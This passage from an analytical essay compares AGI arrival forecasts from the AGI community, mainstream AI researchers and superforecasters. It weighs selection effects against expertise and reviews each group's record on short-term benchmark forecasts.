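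| Winter Intelligence attendees (35) | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | Name a year | 2050 | None |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI attendees (72) | Late 2012 | Most professions | Name a year | 2040 | Next row |
| Müller and Bostrom: three other groups (98) | 2012–13 | Most professions | Name a year | 2048–2050 | Row above |
| ESPAI, both formats (1,714) | October 2023 | Every task | Name a year or a probability | 2047 | None |
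| ESPAI, year format only (875) | October 2023 | Every task | Name a year | 2040 | AI Digest, in part |
| AI Digest forecasters (421) | Around the start of 2025 | Every task, or every cognitive task | Median year | 2030 | ESPAI year format, in part |
| Summit attendees (59) | February 2026 | Over 90% of roles, physical work included | Name a year | 2033 | None |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Non-physical work, with a cost limit and panel agreement | Name a year, if before 2100 | 2050 | Next row |
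| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | Name a year, if before 2100 | 2047 | Row above |

Müller and Bostrom's survey is the only like-for-like comparison of the two communities, and it is more than a decade old. The closest recent comparison is between the AI Digest forecasters and the ESPAI respondents who named years. If Epoch AI has the definition right, both groups were forecasting the same event, and the gap is again ten years.

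But the AI Digest forecasters answered more than a year after the October 2023 ESPAI survey. About two-thirds of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3, a model that greatly raised the best scores on difficult mathematics and coding tests. Another shift like the one between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds would have been more than enough to close the gap, so this comparison is weak evidence that the AI Digest sample was more bullish than mainstream researchers would have been at the time.

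## Selection, knowledge and track record

If the AGI community expects AGI to arrive a decade or more earlier than mainstream researchers do, its members may know something that others don't. They may also have joined because they already expected AGI soon. The gap would then be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joins the community rather than from what members learn there.

### How selection produces a gap

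AI Impacts assumes that forecasts of human-level AI rest largely on personal judgment. The dates people give depend on what they know about AI, but also on things that have little to do with that knowledge, such as general optimism or a particular reading of the history of technology. Temperament would have much less influence if forecasters followed an explicit procedure that others could check.

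The next premise is that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into AI research, and that AI researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Few people want to spend their careers on something they don't expect to see in their lifetime.

AGI researchers should therefore give earlier dates, on average, than randomly chosen people who had learned as much about AI. This can happen even if no individual researcher is biased, because each could be giving the same date they would have given in any other job.

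A hypothetical example shows how large the selection effect could be. In a population of well-informed people, forecasts follow a bell curve with a mean of 2060 and a standard deviation of 15 years. The tenth with the earliest forecasts all go to work on AGI, and nobody else does. The lowest tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, which is 26 years here, so the AGI researchers' mean forecast is about 2034. The mean for everyone else is about 2063. A survey would show a gap of 29 years, even though the AGI researchers know nothing the others don't.

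Real careers also depend on supervisors, job offers and talent. Suppose a tenth of the population still joins, but the inclination to join has a correlation of only 0.5 with an early forecast. Both groups' average forecasts are then half as far from 2060 as before. The joiners average about 2047 and everyone else between 2061 and 2062, a gap of just under 15 years.

With these numbers, a correlation of about 0.34 would produce the ten-year gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and about 0.62 would produce the 18-year gap in the collected public statements. A correlation of 0.34 seems modest for people choosing what to spend their careers on. If forecasts vary more widely than in the example, weaker correlations would produce the same gaps.

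The 2060 in the example is only the average opinion of informed people. If AGI arrived in 2034, the joiners would have been right, even though they joined because of their optimism.

AI Impacts treats the measured gap as a rough upper limit on the selection bias, because other things could also make AGI researchers' dates earlier and selection probably explains no more than the whole gap. That reasoning fails if something else makes their dates later. For example, if selection made their dates 25 years earlier, but they then learned from their work how hard the problem is and added ten years, the gap would be 15 years and the selection bias 25. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could make dates earlier or later, but sees few other reasons to expect an offsetting effect.

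The ceiling also applies only to selection that separates AGI researchers from other AI researchers. If AI as a whole attracts optimists, both groups' forecasts will be too early, and comparing them won't reveal that shared bias.

AI Impacts attributes most of the bias to the AGI group because it is the smaller one. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the joiners are 13 years early and everyone else is less than two years late, because removing a tenth of the population barely changes the average of the rest. If a fraction *p* of the population joins, the joiners' bias is (1 − *p*) times the gap, so when AGI is a small field, the AGI group's bias accounts for nearly all of the gap. Now that several large companies name AGI as their goal, *p* is presumably larger. If half of all AI researchers worked on AGI, the two groups would be equally far from the overall average.

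Selection can distort a pooled forecast when groups contribute out of proportion to their size. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular. It therefore expects pooled predictions to be too early by something like decades.

### Other explanations for the gap

AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. AGI specialists may know more about the relevant research, or may have thought about timelines for longer. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, makes a similar point about the leaders of AI companies in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*. These leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but they are also bullish and have money to raise.

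If knowledge caused the gap, people would predict earlier dates for AGI as they learned about it. If selection caused it, they would already have been predicting early dates when they joined the AGI community. Following the same people from before they chose a field could separate the two explanations, but the surveys of the two communities only included people who had already chosen.

Research on attitudes to risk has the same problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may have made the others more worried, or they may have learned about it because they were already worried.

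If the AGI community has better knowledge, other people should also move toward its forecasts as that knowledge spreads. Mainstream researchers did shorten their HLMI forecast by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, which is some evidence that the AGI community recognized something earlier. But the same shift could have happened if the AGI community had just been optimistic and lucky.

AI Impacts lists further possible causes: wishful thinking, self-serving bias and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Unlike selection, these distort individuals' judgment. If wishful thinking were the main cause, people who dread AGI should expect it later than people who look forward to it. But most of the AI Digest forecasters both expected AGI soon and feared a disaster.

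Career interest is harder to dismiss, because urgency can help both AI companies and AI safety groups raise money. If career interest strongly affected forecasts, the same people should give later dates in private than in public, or later dates after leaving the field. If selection alone explained the gap, there would be no reason to expect either difference.

The two communities may also mean different things by AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the moment a capability first exists, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effects on society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, although software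 can spread much faster.

If the gap existed only because the two groups meant different things, it would disappear once both answered the same question, whereas a gap due to selection would remain. Müller and Bostrom's survey gave both groups the same definition and still found a gap, which is evidence that differences in meaning aren't the whole explanation. However, people can read the same words and imagine different machines.

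### Mainstream researchers and superforecasters

The knowledge explanation is the easiest to test, because people who know more should make better forecasts, and the target dates of some AI forecasts have now passed.

Mainstream researchers did fairly well at first. Levermore (2023) checked 32 narrow milestones from the 2016 ESPAI survey, such as folding laundry and writing good Python code. He estimated that the median forecasts implied about nine successes by February 2023, and he judged that ten had occurred. He also calculated that the researchers had a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability of each event and its outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Making all the researchers' dates 1.5 times more distant, or 1.5 times closer, would have raised their score above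 0.25.

Levermore's judgments about what counted as success were somewhat subjective, but his result is evidence against the idea that mainstream researchers have always underestimated the speed of AI progress. They underestimated it in text generation and coding, but overestimated it in robotics and game playing.

The researchers' later forecasts look worse. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2022 they thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In the December 2024 ESPAI round, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other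 open problems.

Forecasting contests give mixed evidence on whether AI expertise helps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, which was far too low. They underestimated progress again in the contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

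The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had the opposite result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. The experts also expected advanced AI sooner. Their median date was 2046, compared with 2060 for superforecasters, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, although only nine AI experts answered that question.

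That seems to favour the knowledge explanation, but the tournament's climate questions complicate it. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. In both AI and climate, the experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, but this made them more accurate only in AI. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate. These results are roughly what one would expect if fields attract people who are optimistic about them.

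### The AGI community's forecasts

The AI Digest forecasters are the best-scored sample from the AGI community. Epoch AI compared their median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
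| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was still open, which makes that forecast slightly less impressive than it looks. Even so, the forecasters were very close on two benchmarks, and their errors on the other three went in both directions. People selected for excessive optimism should have overestimated progress more consistently.

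They overestimated public concern about technology more than threefold and underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a current figure, the two- to threefold growth many of them assumed would have led to a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

Epoch AI also compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores and was slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. This is evidence against the idea that the shortest timelines reflect the best knowledge. However, 90% of the sample expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison is mostly between short timelines and slightly longer ones.

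FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between the AI Digest forecasters and LEAP, a broader panel. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and says he was more bullish than most. AI passed that level in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest forecasters answered more than half a year before Todd and were much closer. One benchmark can't establish a general advantage, but here a sample from the AGI community was more accurate despite having less recent information.

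LEAP's experts also underestimated the pace of AI progress in coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports their median forecast that AI would solve 33% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched that score soon afterwards. The score represents only five problems out of 15, however, and a commenter on the institute's post noted that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest.

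Something similar happened in spring 2026, when LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was a task that takes a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the research organisation METR had reported a result of 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed.

Todd reviewed forecasts covering 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders had expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to review. But he also found that his own forecasts had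 underestimated progress.

Todd's ranking is close to a ranking by optimism. *Introducing LEAP* had already reported that experts expected much faster progress than the public did, but significantly slower progress than the leaders of frontier companies did. When progress is unusually fast, the more optimistic groups will tend to score better whether or not they know more. The many benchmarks he discusses are not many independent tests, because the same improvements in AI models raised most of the scores.

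Forecasters can still be too optimistic in such a period. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

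An error of that size would not explain a gap of decades. If the Summit attendees' median of seven years were too short by the same proportion as *AI 2027*'s original 65%, the corrected date would be about 2037. But an error in forecasting a single year's progress may not apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### What short-term scores leave open

Most of the people with scored forecasts were not in the older comparisons. Nobody has scored forecasts on questions like these from the 2012 AGI conference attendees or the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed. The AI Digest sample is mostly junior, and the company leaders are a handful of executives. ESPAI's researchers are the main exception, but no group of AGI researchers answered the same short-term questions at the same time.

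Benchmark forecasts may also fail to capture what people disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmark progress reveals about progress towards HLMI. Two such people could predict next year's scores equally well and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

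Progress on other measures has not matched progress on benchmarks. Open Philanthropy examined a forecasting tournament on Metaculus and found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. GDP and employment effects may be closer to what people mean by AGI than a mathematics score is, and so far they have not been evidence against long timelines.

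The XPT provides one direct test of whether short-term accuracy carries over to longer-term questions, though those questions concern risk rather than AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk.

The tournament also included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would clearly favour the experts, but a no would barely separate the two groups, with Brier scores of 0.0081 for the experts and 0.0001 for the superforecasters.
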